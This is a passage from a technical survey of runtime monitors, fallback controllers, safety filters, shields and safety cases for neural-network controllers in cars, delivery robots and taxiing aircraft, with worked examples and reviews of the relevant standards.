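The fallback must also keep working despite whatever made the network fail. Nesti and colleagues run the network under Linux and put the monitor, the fallback and the connections to the sensors and actuators in a separate partition of the same chip, under a real-time operating system, so the fallback keeps running after a crash or cyber-attack on the Linux side. If the network's command arrives too late, the monitor can switch to the fallback, as it does after a failed check.

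### Switching too late

A monitor with too short a horizon may switch too late for the car to stop. With a one-second horizon, a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit a stationary obstacle at almost 17 m/s, even if it immediately braked at 3 m/s².

An inaccurate vehicle model has a similar effect. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Their monitor predicts the robot's state and tests whether it lies in a precomputed set from which the fallback can recover. They injected faults into the main controller in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof. Predicting one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and it never strayed more than 0.982 m from its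 path.

It was far from enough on the real robot. The table shows the combined results for three fallback arrangements on circular paths of three curvatures.

| Periods ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The theorem was correct for its model, but the model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. By the time the monitor switched to the fallback, the robot could already be outside the set from which the real fallback could recover it in time. Looking 15 periods ahead solved the problem in these tests, but Jäger and colleagues found that horizon by trial, so there is no proof that the margin is enough. They suggest including the missing effects in the offline analysis. A monitor based on state intervals could also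 cover these effects with wider disturbance bounds, if an engineer can justify those bounds.

### The racing-car experiments

The most extensive tests of a Simplex system with neural controllers come from the one-tenth-scale racing car described in the previous section. In their first study, Musau and colleagues used four learned controllers, all of which set only the steering angle:

- a network that steers from camera images, trained to imitate a path-following controller;
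- a small network that steers from nine laser distance measurements, trained in the same way;
- a network of the same size that learned by trial and error to make fast progress around the track (the algorithm is called SAC);
- a single matrix of weights applied to 271 laser measurements, also trained by trial and error (ARS).

All four controllers learned to drive at 1 m/s on a track without obstacles. The tests varied the speed and placed six traffic cones at random positions, which were given to the monitor. Whenever the predicted set touched a cone or a wall, a fallback controller took over and steered towards the widest gap. The learned controller regained control only after its commands had passed 25 consecutive checks, which took 1.25 s.

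The table gives the share of time under the fallback in the simulated runs with cones.

| Main controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 22% | 46% | 62% |
| Laser network | 17% | 39% | 67% |
| SAC | 57% | 87% | 91% |
| ARS | 33% | 54% | 74% |

Removing the cones helped the two imitating networks at low speed but made little difference to SAC, which took corners aggressively. Without cones, the laser network needed the fallback less than 1% of the time at 0.5 m/s.

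The car collided in 93 of 1,440 one-minute runs. Fifty-three of these collisions happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitating networks. If the runs were spread evenly over the settings, those networks collided in 22% of their runs at that speed, compared with about 3% of runs elsewhere. Musau and colleagues eliminated these collisions by extending the one-second horizon, which suggests that the monitor had been switching too late. They also mention that friction differs between the simulator and the real car.

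The real car had no collisions in 80 runs. The track had no cones and was mostly less than 1 m wide. The fallback was in control 74 to 91% of the time, so the runs were more a test of the fallback than of the learned controllers.

The first study doesn't count collisions without the monitor, so its 93.5% success rate can't show how many the monitor prevented. The follow-up study by Musau and colleagues does, with moving opponents on the track. It compares three main controllers: one that follows a fixed path, the camera network, and one that steers towards the widest gap. The fallback is a cautious version of the gap follower, which drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if an obstacle comes within 0.5 m. It hands control back after 30 periods (1.5 s). The study reports percentages for twelve settings with five runs each, which add up to these totals:

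| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor clearly helped the first two controllers. With the gap follower, total collisions increased, although Musau and colleagues write that they decreased. All ten collisions with the monitor on occurred at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of opponents, a setting in which the gap follower alone had none in ten runs.

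The paper doesn't explain this result. The fallback may have made the car an obstacle. The monitor accepted only about 17% of the commands in those runs, so the car must have spent most of its time at 0.3 m/s or less, while its opponents drove at 0.5 m/s and could have hit it from behind. But the same speed with more opponents produced no collisions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Musau and colleagues have no safety proof for their fallback, so they have no set $S$, and step 5 of the Simplex procedure replaces one unverified command with another. The replacement was better in most settings, but the ten collisions show that an engineer can't assume it will be.

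Their monitor also assumes that the present command stays fixed, so a passed check doesn't show that the network's later commands or a later switch to the fallback would be safe. To check the switch, the monitor would have to predict the car's motion under the network's command for one period and then under the fallback until the car stops. It wouldn't need the network's weights to do this.

### Changing the command as little as possible

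Full braking is a drastic response when the prediction misses the safe set by only 2 cm. In the earlier example, the network commanded an acceleration of 1 m/s², but any command up to about 0.97 m/s² would have passed the check. A safety filter finds the permitted command closest to the network's and sends it to the actuators.

Most safety filters use a control barrier function, which is a barrier function $h$ of the kind introduced in the previous section. The filter accepts a command only if

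$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The condition allows $h$ to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For the stopping-distance function $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ from the previous section, the rate of change is $\dot h = -v(1+a/b)$, where $a$ is the commanded acceleration. The condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

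At $h=0$ this requires full braking, $a\le -b$. Further away, $\gamma$ determines how early the filter begins to intervene.

If the monitor has only a state interval $X$, the condition must hold for every state in it:

$$\min_{x\in X}\left[\dot h(x,a)+\gamma h(x)\right]\ge 0.$$

The worst case for the approaching car is the shortest distance together with the highest speed. The table gives the highest permitted acceleration for $b=3$ m/s².

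| Distance and speed | $\gamma = 1$ per second | $\gamma=2$ per second |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 80 m and 20 m/s | −1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 79 to 81 m and 19.5 to 20.5 m/s | −1.7 m/s² | −0.4 m/s² |

With exact values and $\gamma=2$, the filter would leave a command of 0.5 m/s² unchanged, but with the interval it would make the car brake gently. For more complicated vehicle models, interval arithmetic can provide a lower bound for the minimum. Using this bound keeps the filter sound but may restrict the command more than necessary.

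The condition applies to a single instant, but the car holds each command until the next one. A digital filter must therefore satisfy the condition at every state the car could pass through in that time.

A filter may also find no permitted command. If the interval contains states with $h<0$, the formula can require harder braking than the car can manage. Several constraints can also conflict, such as when the car must brake for an obstacle and keep its distance from a lorry behind. Jäger and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of safety filters, along with rapid switching of the constraint near the edge of the safe set, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators. If the command enters the vehicle's equations linearly, the filter only has to solve a standard convex problem. Otherwise the optimisation is harder, and an engineer may be unable to guarantee that it finishes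 in time. The vehicle needs a fallback for all these cases.

Another option is to blend the two commands, with more weight on the fallback as the vehicle nears the edge of the safe set. This gives smoother motion but is hard to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average of the two commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

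### Shields

For a vehicle model with a finite number of states and actions, a shield does the same job as a safety filter. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) computes a shield by treating driving as a game. In each turn the controller chooses an action, and the environment then chooses the worst disturbance. An algorithm removes every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, marks any state with no actions left as unsafe, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

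For example, a road is divided into 1 m cells with a wall at cell 10, and the number of cells a car moves can change by at most one per step. A car at cell 4 has just moved two cells, so it can next move one, two or three. If it moves three, it reaches cell 7 and must then move at least two cells and then at least one, which takes it into the wall. The shield blocks that action and allows the other two. If the car were at cell 3 instead, the shield would allow all three, since the car could still stop at cell 9.

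Within its model, a shield interferes as little as possible because it blocks an action only if no later choice could still guarantee safety. But if the grid is coarse or the assumed disturbances are too large, the shield also blocks actions that would be safe in the real vehicle.

The position alone isn't enough to decide in this example, because the limit is on the change in movement. Cano and colleagues extend shields to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They prove that the shield must store one past position for a speed limit, two for acceleration and three for jerk. On a road with 100 cells, a shield for jerk therefore has to cover a million possible histories, while the standard construction stores one more position and has to cover 100 million. Cano and colleagues reduce the work further by solving the speed limit first and then ignoring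 every history that breaks it.

Shields normally assume that the state is known. With a state interval, the vehicle may only take an action that the shield allows for every state in the interval, and there may be no such action. Suppose an obstacle lies directly ahead, and the car has just enough room to pass on the left if it is slightly left of centre, or on the right if it is slightly right of centre. If the interval includes both positions, neither action is certain to be safe, even though every possible state has a safe action. The game could rule this out in advance only by treating the whole interval as its state, which would make the game much larger.

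### Keeping a verified stopping plan

Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and co-workers developed a different approach for road vehicles. The car always keeps a verified plan that ends in a safe state, usually a standstill. In each planning cycle, it proposes a new plan with a short stretch of normal driving followed by a stopping manoeuvre. If the monitor can verify the whole new plan, the car switches to it. Otherwise, the car continues with the old plan, including its stopping manoeuvre.

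Suppose the road is clear for 80 m and the car travels at 20 m/s. Its first plan is to hold this speed for 0.5 s and then brake at 3 m/s². It would stop after 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 m, so the plan passes. Half a second later, the car proposes to hold its speed for another 0.5 s before braking. It would then stop 86.7 m from its starting point, so the check fails. The car starts braking as first planned, and would stop 3.3 m before the end of the clear stretch. If the road ahead clears while it brakes, a later plan passes and the car speeds up again.

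The verified plan remains in force whenever a new plan fails its check, whether the new plan is dangerous, the bounds are too wide, or the calculation ran out of time. This suits a monitor with slow or loose calculations, because the vehicle brakes early instead of carrying out an unverified manoeuvre. The method also doesn't need a set $S$ that covers every situation in advance, since each check concerns only the present situation.

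The check must cover every position the car could occupy while following the stored plan, given its state interval, disturbances and tracking error. It must compare these positions with all the places other road users could reach before the car stops. If another driver accelerates harder than the check allows for, the plan may no longer be safe.

### Tolerating a temporary loss of long-term safety

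A fallback that intervenes after every failed check can make a vehicle almost unusable. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) combines two checks to reduce interventions. The long-term check comes from a mathematical proof made before the drive and tests whether the car can still reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed. The short-term check computes a reachable set with Flow* and tests whether it touches an obstacle or the edge of the track.

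If both checks pass, the car is in the green zone. If only the long-term check fails, it is in the yellow zone and the network keeps control. The fallback takes over only in the red zone, where the short-term check fails. To prepare for this, the monitor keeps a list of target states that pass both checks. In the yellow zone, the monitor extends the list by trying commands close to the last safe one. When the fallback takes over, it steers towards the most recent target.

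In simulation, a network trained to imitate a path-following controller drove well on an L-shaped track. The long-term check still raised alarms, for example when the car corrected a deviation more gently than the proof allowed, but the short-term check raised none. The long-term check alone would have triggered the fallback often and unnecessarily. On two other tracks, the network drove off the road without the monitor but stayed on it when the monitor combined both checks. The system also got past three moving obstacles.

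This tolerance is reasonable because the long-term check concerns waypoints and speeds, not the edges of the road, so a car that fails it may simply arrive at the wrong place. The same rule would be dangerous if the long-term check tested whether the car can still stop. The car in the previous section that could no longer stop before a traffic queue would still pass a one-second collision check and be in the yellow zone.

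The vehicle might not return to the green zone either. Lin and colleagues search for target states by sampling, which may not find one, and the fallback gets as close to the target as it can but may not reach it. They list both problems as future work.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

Different fallback controllers can recover a vehicle from different states, so Jäger and colleagues use several to let the monitor accept more of the network's commands. Before the drive, they compute the combinations of heading and distance from the path from which each fallback can recover without breaking the 1 m limit. During the drive, the monitor accepts a command if at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state, and it records which one. If a later command fails this check for every fallback, the recorded one takes over. It can hand over to a faster fallback as soon as the robot enters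 the set of states from which that fallback can recover.

The sets also depend on how sharply the path bends. The monitor estimates the range of curvatures that the robot could meet during a recovery and accepts only states that are recoverable for every curvature in that range. This allows more states than using a single set that has to cover all possible curvatures.

The robot had two fallbacks, one at 1.0 m/s that could recover from more states and one at 1.5 m/s that usually recovered faster. In simulation, each fallback alone had to take over at about 0.4 m from the path on average. With both available, the average rose to 0.44 m and the largest distance rose from 0.66 to 0.71 m, a modest gain. The decision took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.1 ms of the 50 ms control period, because the slow calculations, which took about 100 minutes for each fallback, were done before the drive.

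On the real robot, the second fallback also introduced a risk. All three violations with the ten-period prediction occurred when both fallbacks were available, and Jäger and colleagues attribute them to switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. In a later test, a neural network controlled the robot on an urban route with a 12-period prediction. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in all three runs, with about one brief intervention per run.

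Their monitor tests a single predicted state. With a state interval, the whole interval must lie in the set of a single fallback, so that this fallback can recover from every state in it. If the first fallback works only for the left half of the interval and the second only for the right half, the monitor can't determine which one to use, so it must reject the command.

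## Assumptions, fault detection and the place of the monitor in a safety case

A certified verdict means that the vehicle is in the safe set if certain assumptions hold. The soundness proof shows that the verdict follows from these assumptions, but engineers need measurements and judgement to decide whether the assumptions hold for a real vehicle on the road.

### What a certified verdict assumes

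| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting box contains the true state | The bounds can exclude the true state until readings correct them | A start from standstill, or a first box built from sensor readings and their full error |
| Noise and disturbances stay within their limits | The bounds can exclude the true state at any time | Sensor tests, recorded drives, physical limits |
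| The model describes the vehicle and its network | Predictions can be wrong in every period | Comparison of predictions with recorded motion |
| The safe set contains only safe states | The vehicle can be in the set and still be in danger | Hazard analysis, brake tests, an invariance proof |
| Rounding never makes an interval too narrow | The bounds can miss the true state by a small amount | Outward rounding, verified software |
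| The answer arrives in time | The verdict describes a state that the vehicle has already left | Worst-case timing tests, an enforced deadline |

An error in the starting box fades if the observer's gain is well chosen, but this can take time. Suppose the upper bound on the lead car's acceleration starts 1 m/s² too low. In the cruise-control model, this error falls each period to at most 0.8 times its previous value, so the bound can still be 0.11 m/s² too low after one second.

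Noise limits are harder to justify. Engineers often describe sensor noise with a bell curve, which has no hard limits. If they set the limit at three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 falls outside it. At ten readings per second, each sensor breaks the assumption every 37 s on average. With a limit of six standard deviations, this would happen about once every 1.6 years of continuous driving, but only if the bell curve still fits that far out. A radar echo from a crash barrier can produce an error of many metres, however small the ordinary noise is.

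Recorded drives can support a limit but cannot prove it. If a million independent readings all stay within the limit, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most about three readings in a million exceed it. That still allows one exceedance every nine hours. Successive readings in a drive resemble each other, so a million of them provide less evidence than a million independent ones.

The limit on the lead car's braking matters even more. The simulations cap it at 3 m/s², but an ordinary car on dry tarmac can brake at about 8 m/s², which stops it from 30 m/s in 56 m instead of 150 m. If the ego car brakes at only 3 m/s² from the same speed, a safe set based on the simulations' limit could leave the gap 94 m too short.

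An engineer can test the model by checking, at each time step of recorded drives, whether the difference between the predicted and actual motion stays within the disturbance bounds. For example, the cruise-control equations leave out slopes, and a 5% downhill slope adds about 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration. The engineer can then widen the disturbance bounds to cover this. Without such an allowance, the vehicle may be unsafe even if the theorem is correct, as the tests of the delivery robot showed.

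If the monitor bounds the network's commands, the model also includes the network's weights. If a software update changes the weights in the controller but not in the monitor, the monitor still computes command bounds for the old network.

No observer can check whether the safe set is the right one. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes simulations of an aircraft taxiing along a runway using a camera-based network. A run succeeded if the aircraft's distance from the centreline stayed below a threshold. Almost no runs succeeded with a threshold of 30 ft, about half did with 40 ft, and all did with 50 ft, although the steering had not improved. An engineer therefore has to derive the threshold from the width of the runway, not from the pass rate.

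Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can exceed a tight noise limit. In 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring values near 100,000 m are about 8 mm apart. If a monitor stores the two cars' positions along a 100 km road in this format, rounding can change the gap between them by up to 8 mm, eight times the noise limit in Lan and colleagues' simulation. Storing the gap itself avoids this problem, but the general solution is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Optimisation solvers need similar care, because one that uses ordinary arithmetic can report a minimum slightly above the true one.

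The monitor must also answer on time, because a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a single control period of 0.1 s. Average computing times are a poor guide to the slowest case. Nesti and colleagues warn that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make its delays highly variable, especially when several networks share one processor. The fast parallel methods for computing bounds run on the same hardware, so the same concern applies to them. The simplest protection is a deadline after which the vehicle treats a missing answer as a failed check.

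### When a reading contradicts the bounds

The intervals can reveal some broken assumptions while the vehicle is driving. If all assumptions hold, every reading lies inside the interval the monitor predicted for it. A reading outside that interval means that at least one assumption is false, although it doesn't show which one. The radar may be faulty, the lead car may have braked harder than the assumed limit, or the model may be wrong.

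Lan and colleagues use two such tests. The command check compares the command that reaches the actuators with the bounds on the network's output:

$$u(t) \notin [\underline{u}(t),\ \overline{u}(t)] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{fault}.$$

The measurement check compares each new reading with its predicted interval:

$$y(t+1) \notin [\underline{y}(t+1),\ \overline{y}(t+1)] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{fault}.$$

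Their paper prints $y(t)$ on the left of this second test, but the accompanying text makes clear that it means the reading at $t+1$.

They tried both checks in the cruise-control simulation with three faults. One was the actuator fault mentioned earlier, which adds an oscillating error to the command. For the other two, they assumed that the lead car sends its position and speed to the ego car by radio, and they falsified either the position or the speed. Such errors could come from a badly calibrated sensor in the lead car or an attack on the radio link.

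| Fault | Amplitude | Period | Command check | Gap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator | 0.3 m/s² | 4 s | Detected with mixed-integer bounds, missed with auxiliary networks | Not reported |
| Lead position | 5 m | 10 s | Missed with both | Detected with both |
| Lead speed | 1 m/s | 10 s | Missed with both | Detected with both |

The actuator result follows from the width of the command interval. The command check is certain to catch a fault only if the fault is larger than that width. It catches a smaller fault only when the network's true command is close enough to one end of the interval.

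Narrow command bounds did not help detect the falsified radio data. Lan and colleagues explain that a nonlinear network may respond to a large input error with a small change in its command. When the road ahead is clear, for instance, the controller should hold the set speed, so a 5 m error in the lead car's position makes little difference. The command then looks normal even though the network's input is false.

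The gap check works because position and speed have to agree. Over one period, the gap changes by roughly the relative speed multiplied by 0.1 s, so a speed error of 1 m/s shifts the predicted gap by about 0.1 m. This is 100 times the noise limit in the simulation, so the error is easy to detect. With a radar accurate only to within 0.5 m, the monitor would have to compare readings more than a second apart to be sure of finding the same error.

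An alarm from either check means that one of the monitor's assumptions is false, so the state bounds used in the containment check may be wrong. The monitor should then stop certifying states until it can rebuild the bounds from data that can still reasonably be trusted.

Redundant sensors can help the monitor identify a faulty sensor. Suppose a radar puts the gap between 38 and 39 m, a camera puts it between 37 and 40 m, and a laser scanner puts it between 41 and 42 m. The scanner's interval overlaps with neither of the others. If at most one sensor is faulty, it must be the scanner, because otherwise both the radar and the camera would be wrong.

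### Faults that stay inside the interval

Neither check can detect a fault that keeps the value inside its interval. How much this matters depends on where the fault occurs.

An actuator fault may not invalidate the state bounds. If the observer uses the whole command interval in its update, it has already allowed for every command in that interval, including the faulty one, so the bounds remain sound and the containment check still works.

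A hidden sensor fault is more dangerous, because the observer uses the faulty reading to correct its bounds. Suppose the ego car travels at exactly 20 m/s and needs a gap of 38 m. The monitor has predicted a gap between 37 and 41 m and assumes a radar error of at most 0.5 m, so it accepts any reading from 36.5 to 41.5 m. The true gap is 37.6 m, but a fault makes the radar read 39 m. The monitor accepts the reading, computes a gap between 38.5 and 39.5 m, and certifies the car as safe, although it is 0.4 m too close.

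Slow sensor drift can cause much larger errors. In the single-state observer from the section on state bounds, the disturbance is at most 0.1 and the noise at most 0.05. With a gain of 1, the observer accepts any reading within 0.2 of the previous one. If the vehicle stands still while the sensor drifts by 0.1 per step, no reading fails the check. After 50 steps, the bounds are centred about 5 units from the true position. An attacker who knows the bounds could produce this drift deliberately.

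The false readings are consistent with a vehicle that really is moving slowly, so more computation can't solve the problem. The monitor needs another source that doesn't share the fault, such as a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero.

### A worked safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Many engineers use the term assurance case, which can also cover other properties. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) reports a growing consensus in standards work that such cases are valuable for systems with machine-learning components.

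A monitor with a fallback controller could support the claim that, on dry motorways at up to 30 m/s, no command from the neural network causes the car to hit a vehicle ahead in its lane. The argument for this claim has five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Assumptions | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor takes every vehicle ahead into account | The sensors detect all of them | Detection tests in traffic | A motorcycle that no sensor reports |
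| The state interval contains the true state | Noise, disturbances and model are within limits | Soundness proof, sensor tests, recorded drives | Sensor errors that stay inside the predicted interval |
| The fallback can avoid a collision from every state in the safe set | The ego car brakes at 3 m/s² or more, the lead car at 8 m/s² or less | Invariance proof, brake tests | Worn brakes, or a lead car that crashes and stops abruptly |
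| Only commands that pass the check, or the fallback's own, reach the actuators | The monitor and the switch work even if the network fails | Software verification, injected faults | A hardware failure that disables everything |
| The fallback acts in time | Delays stay below the allowance | Timing tests under full load | A rare delay that the tests didn't produce |

The car must also start inside the safe set. If it does and all five supporting claims hold, the switching condition keeps the car there and the main claim follows. The overall risk therefore depends on how often a supporting claim fails. The rate at which at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual rates, even if the failures are related.

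Suppose the five rates, in the order of the table, are 50, 20, 10, 0.1 and 1 per million hours. They add up to 81.1 per million hours, or about one failure every 12,300 hours. This is an upper limit on the collision rate, because not every failure leads to a collision. A perfect switch would lower the limit by about 0.1%, while halving the number of undetected vehicles would lower it by 31%. In this example, further work on the proof or the software would make the car only slightly safer.

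The rates themselves need evidence. Engineers who rely on driving data alone need about 300,000 hours without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that it happens at most ten times per million hours. For rare events, they therefore have to combine driving data with physical arguments and component tests.

Engineers can multiply the network's failure rate by the monitor's only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, multiplication gives one missed error in 100,000 hours. But in the cruise-control example, both use the same readings, so a radar that reads 1.4 m too long can make the network follow too closely and also make the monitor certify the result.

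Asaadi and colleagues go beyond listing claims and develop a quantitative measure of assurance that a learning-enabled system is dependable. Any such measure still depends on the evidence for each assumption.

### Sound verdicts and safe vehicles

A sound verdict applies to only one state and one safe set. A certified gap does not account for a pedestrian on the road or a car approaching from behind. In the racing-car study, the monitor may have caused collisions by making its car slow down in traffic. Engineers therefore have to measure how the complete vehicle behaves as well as prove that the bounds are sound.

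Four measures are particularly useful, but each is misleading by itself.

| Measure | Definition | How a poor monitor can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time certified | Certified checks divided by all checks | By certifying everything |
| Needless interventions | Interventions per hour in which the vehicle would have stayed safe without one | By never intervening |
| Missed hazards | Unsafe states that the monitor certified, divided by all unsafe states | By never certifying anything |
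| Reaction time | Longest time from the start of a hazard to the effect of the response | By reacting quickly to the few hazards it detects |

To count missed hazards, engineers need a reference measurement more accurate than the monitor's own sensors. A sound monitor misses no hazards while its assumptions hold, so every missed hazard is evidence of a broken assumption. Needless interventions are harder to count because nobody can observe what the network would have done after the fallback takes over. Engineers can estimate their number by replaying the situation in a simulator with the monitor switched off.

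Reaction time includes more than computing. A sensor delay of 0.05 s, a wait of up to 0.1 s for the next check, 0.01 s of computing and an actuator lag of 0.5 s add up to as much as 0.66 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 13 m. Reporting only the computing time would leave out 98% of this delay.

All four results depend on speed, weather and traffic, though the racing-car tests showed this only for speed. An average over a mostly empty motorway can hide poor results in dense traffic, so engineers should report results for each condition separately.

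### A taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a safety case for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a controller uses this estimate to steer. The main safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the runway or taxiway. A further aim is to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

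The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements specify and has no unintended functions. For conventional software, they can trace the code back to the requirements. Cofer points out that this is impossible for the network, because nothing in its code corresponds to a design decision. The engineers therefore accept that the network may behave unexpectedly and use monitors to keep this from endangering the aircraft.

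Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline independently of the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from its GPS velocity. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor works from measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

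A separate confidence monitor tests whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal taxiing. A selector chooses the position monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

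The slow command reduces the number of needless stops by giving the network time to improve its estimate and by shortening the stopping distance. For illustration, suppose an aircraft is at most 8 m from the centreline, must stay within 10 m of it, and is heading 5° away from it. At 10 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², the aircraft needs 50 m to stop and drifts another 4.4 m sideways, which could take it past the limit. At 5 m/s it needs 12.5 m and drifts only 1.1 m, so it can still stop in time.

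To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. According to Assured Autonomy, the website of a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. These tests show that the system can cope with one important type of network failure. They don't establish how often the monitors miss hazards or stop the aircraft needlessly, which a complete safety case would need.

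The assurance case combines four arguments: the switching architecture limits the network's influence, the different monitors back each other up, proofs cover the selector and the contingency manager, and the available responses avoid unnecessary stops. Cofer also notes that the approach makes sense only if the monitors and the backup are easier to verify than the network, which isn't guaranteed.

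The monitors in this system estimate positions and their uncertainty, but Cofer doesn't claim that they compute sound state intervals, though an engineer could add them. Suppose the GPS monitor starts with an error of at most 0.5 m and its sideways velocity is accurate to within 0.1 m/s. After 30 s, its position error can be as large as 3.5 m. If it then estimates that the vehicle is 7 m from the centreline, the true distance could be anywhere from 3.5 to 10.5 m, so the check against the 10 m limit is inconclusive. A vision estimate of 7 m that is accurate to within 1 m narrows the range to 6 to 8 m, and the check passes.

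The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor can reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If worn paint or a shadow misleads the vision monitor, its error can spread to the other monitors. Dirt or an insect on the camera lens, which He, Schumann and Yu consider in their own taxiing study, could affect the network and a vision monitor at the same time.

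### What standards ask for

ASTM's aviation standard F3269 is the closest match to the monitors in this field. Cofer's system follows the 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active. That edition mainly concerns unmanned aircraft, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

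The standard describes a version of the Simplex architecture. The "complex function" can be a neural network or any other component without the usual aviation assurance, and the "recovery function" is the fallback. In one example, the unassured component is a pilot, and the system takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

Several of the requirements apply directly to a monitor based on state intervals:

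- The designer must determine the system's coverage and use the system only within it. Coverage consists of the states in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the vehicle safe.
- The designer must quantify all delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.
- The system must check all incoming data for "dynamic consistency", which means comparing independently measured values with the help of known models of behaviour.
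- The fallback may use only data that has passed these checks.

An interval observer could support the consistency requirement, since Lan and colleagues' gap check is this kind of comparison. The definition of coverage needs more care when the state is uncertain, because it combines the sets of all the fallbacks, while the whole state interval has to lie in the set of a single fallback.

ASTM also recommends that the false alarm rate be acceptable, but gives no number, and advises designers not to use a monitor to compensate for a poorly designed main function. None of the requirements calls for state intervals or sound bounds. The designer chooses the monitoring method and has to justify it.

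For cars, the main document on hazards that occur without a fault is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448. It provides a general argument framework and guidance for avoiding unreasonable risk when a function's specification or performance is inadequate. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025, and the second edition was an early working draft in July 2026.

ISO 21448 excludes faults that the ISO 26262 series covers, and it also excludes cybersecurity threats. A radar that works as designed but misjudges distances in heavy rain falls under ISO 21448. A radar with a broken component falls under ISO 26262, and a forged radio message from the lead car is a cybersecurity problem. The measurement check could raise the same alarm in all three cases, so engineers must find the cause to know which part of the safety case it affects.

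ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, published in December 2024. According to ISO, it describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety claim, but it doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. The summary of ISO's draft includes architectural measures for controlling failures, which could include a monitor with a fallback. Neither ISO document's published scope mentions state intervals or any other monitoring algorithm.

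The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidelines with numerous assurance objectives for machine learning in aviation. He and Schumann apply them to a taxiing aircraft in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. A runtime monitor could help meet the group of objectives on mitigating safety risks. It could use interval bounds, but these are not required.

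UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, including road vehicles, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies how the vehicle must behave, including its minimum distance to the vehicle in front. An engineer could use that distance to define the safe set for a containment check, but neither document requires state intervals.
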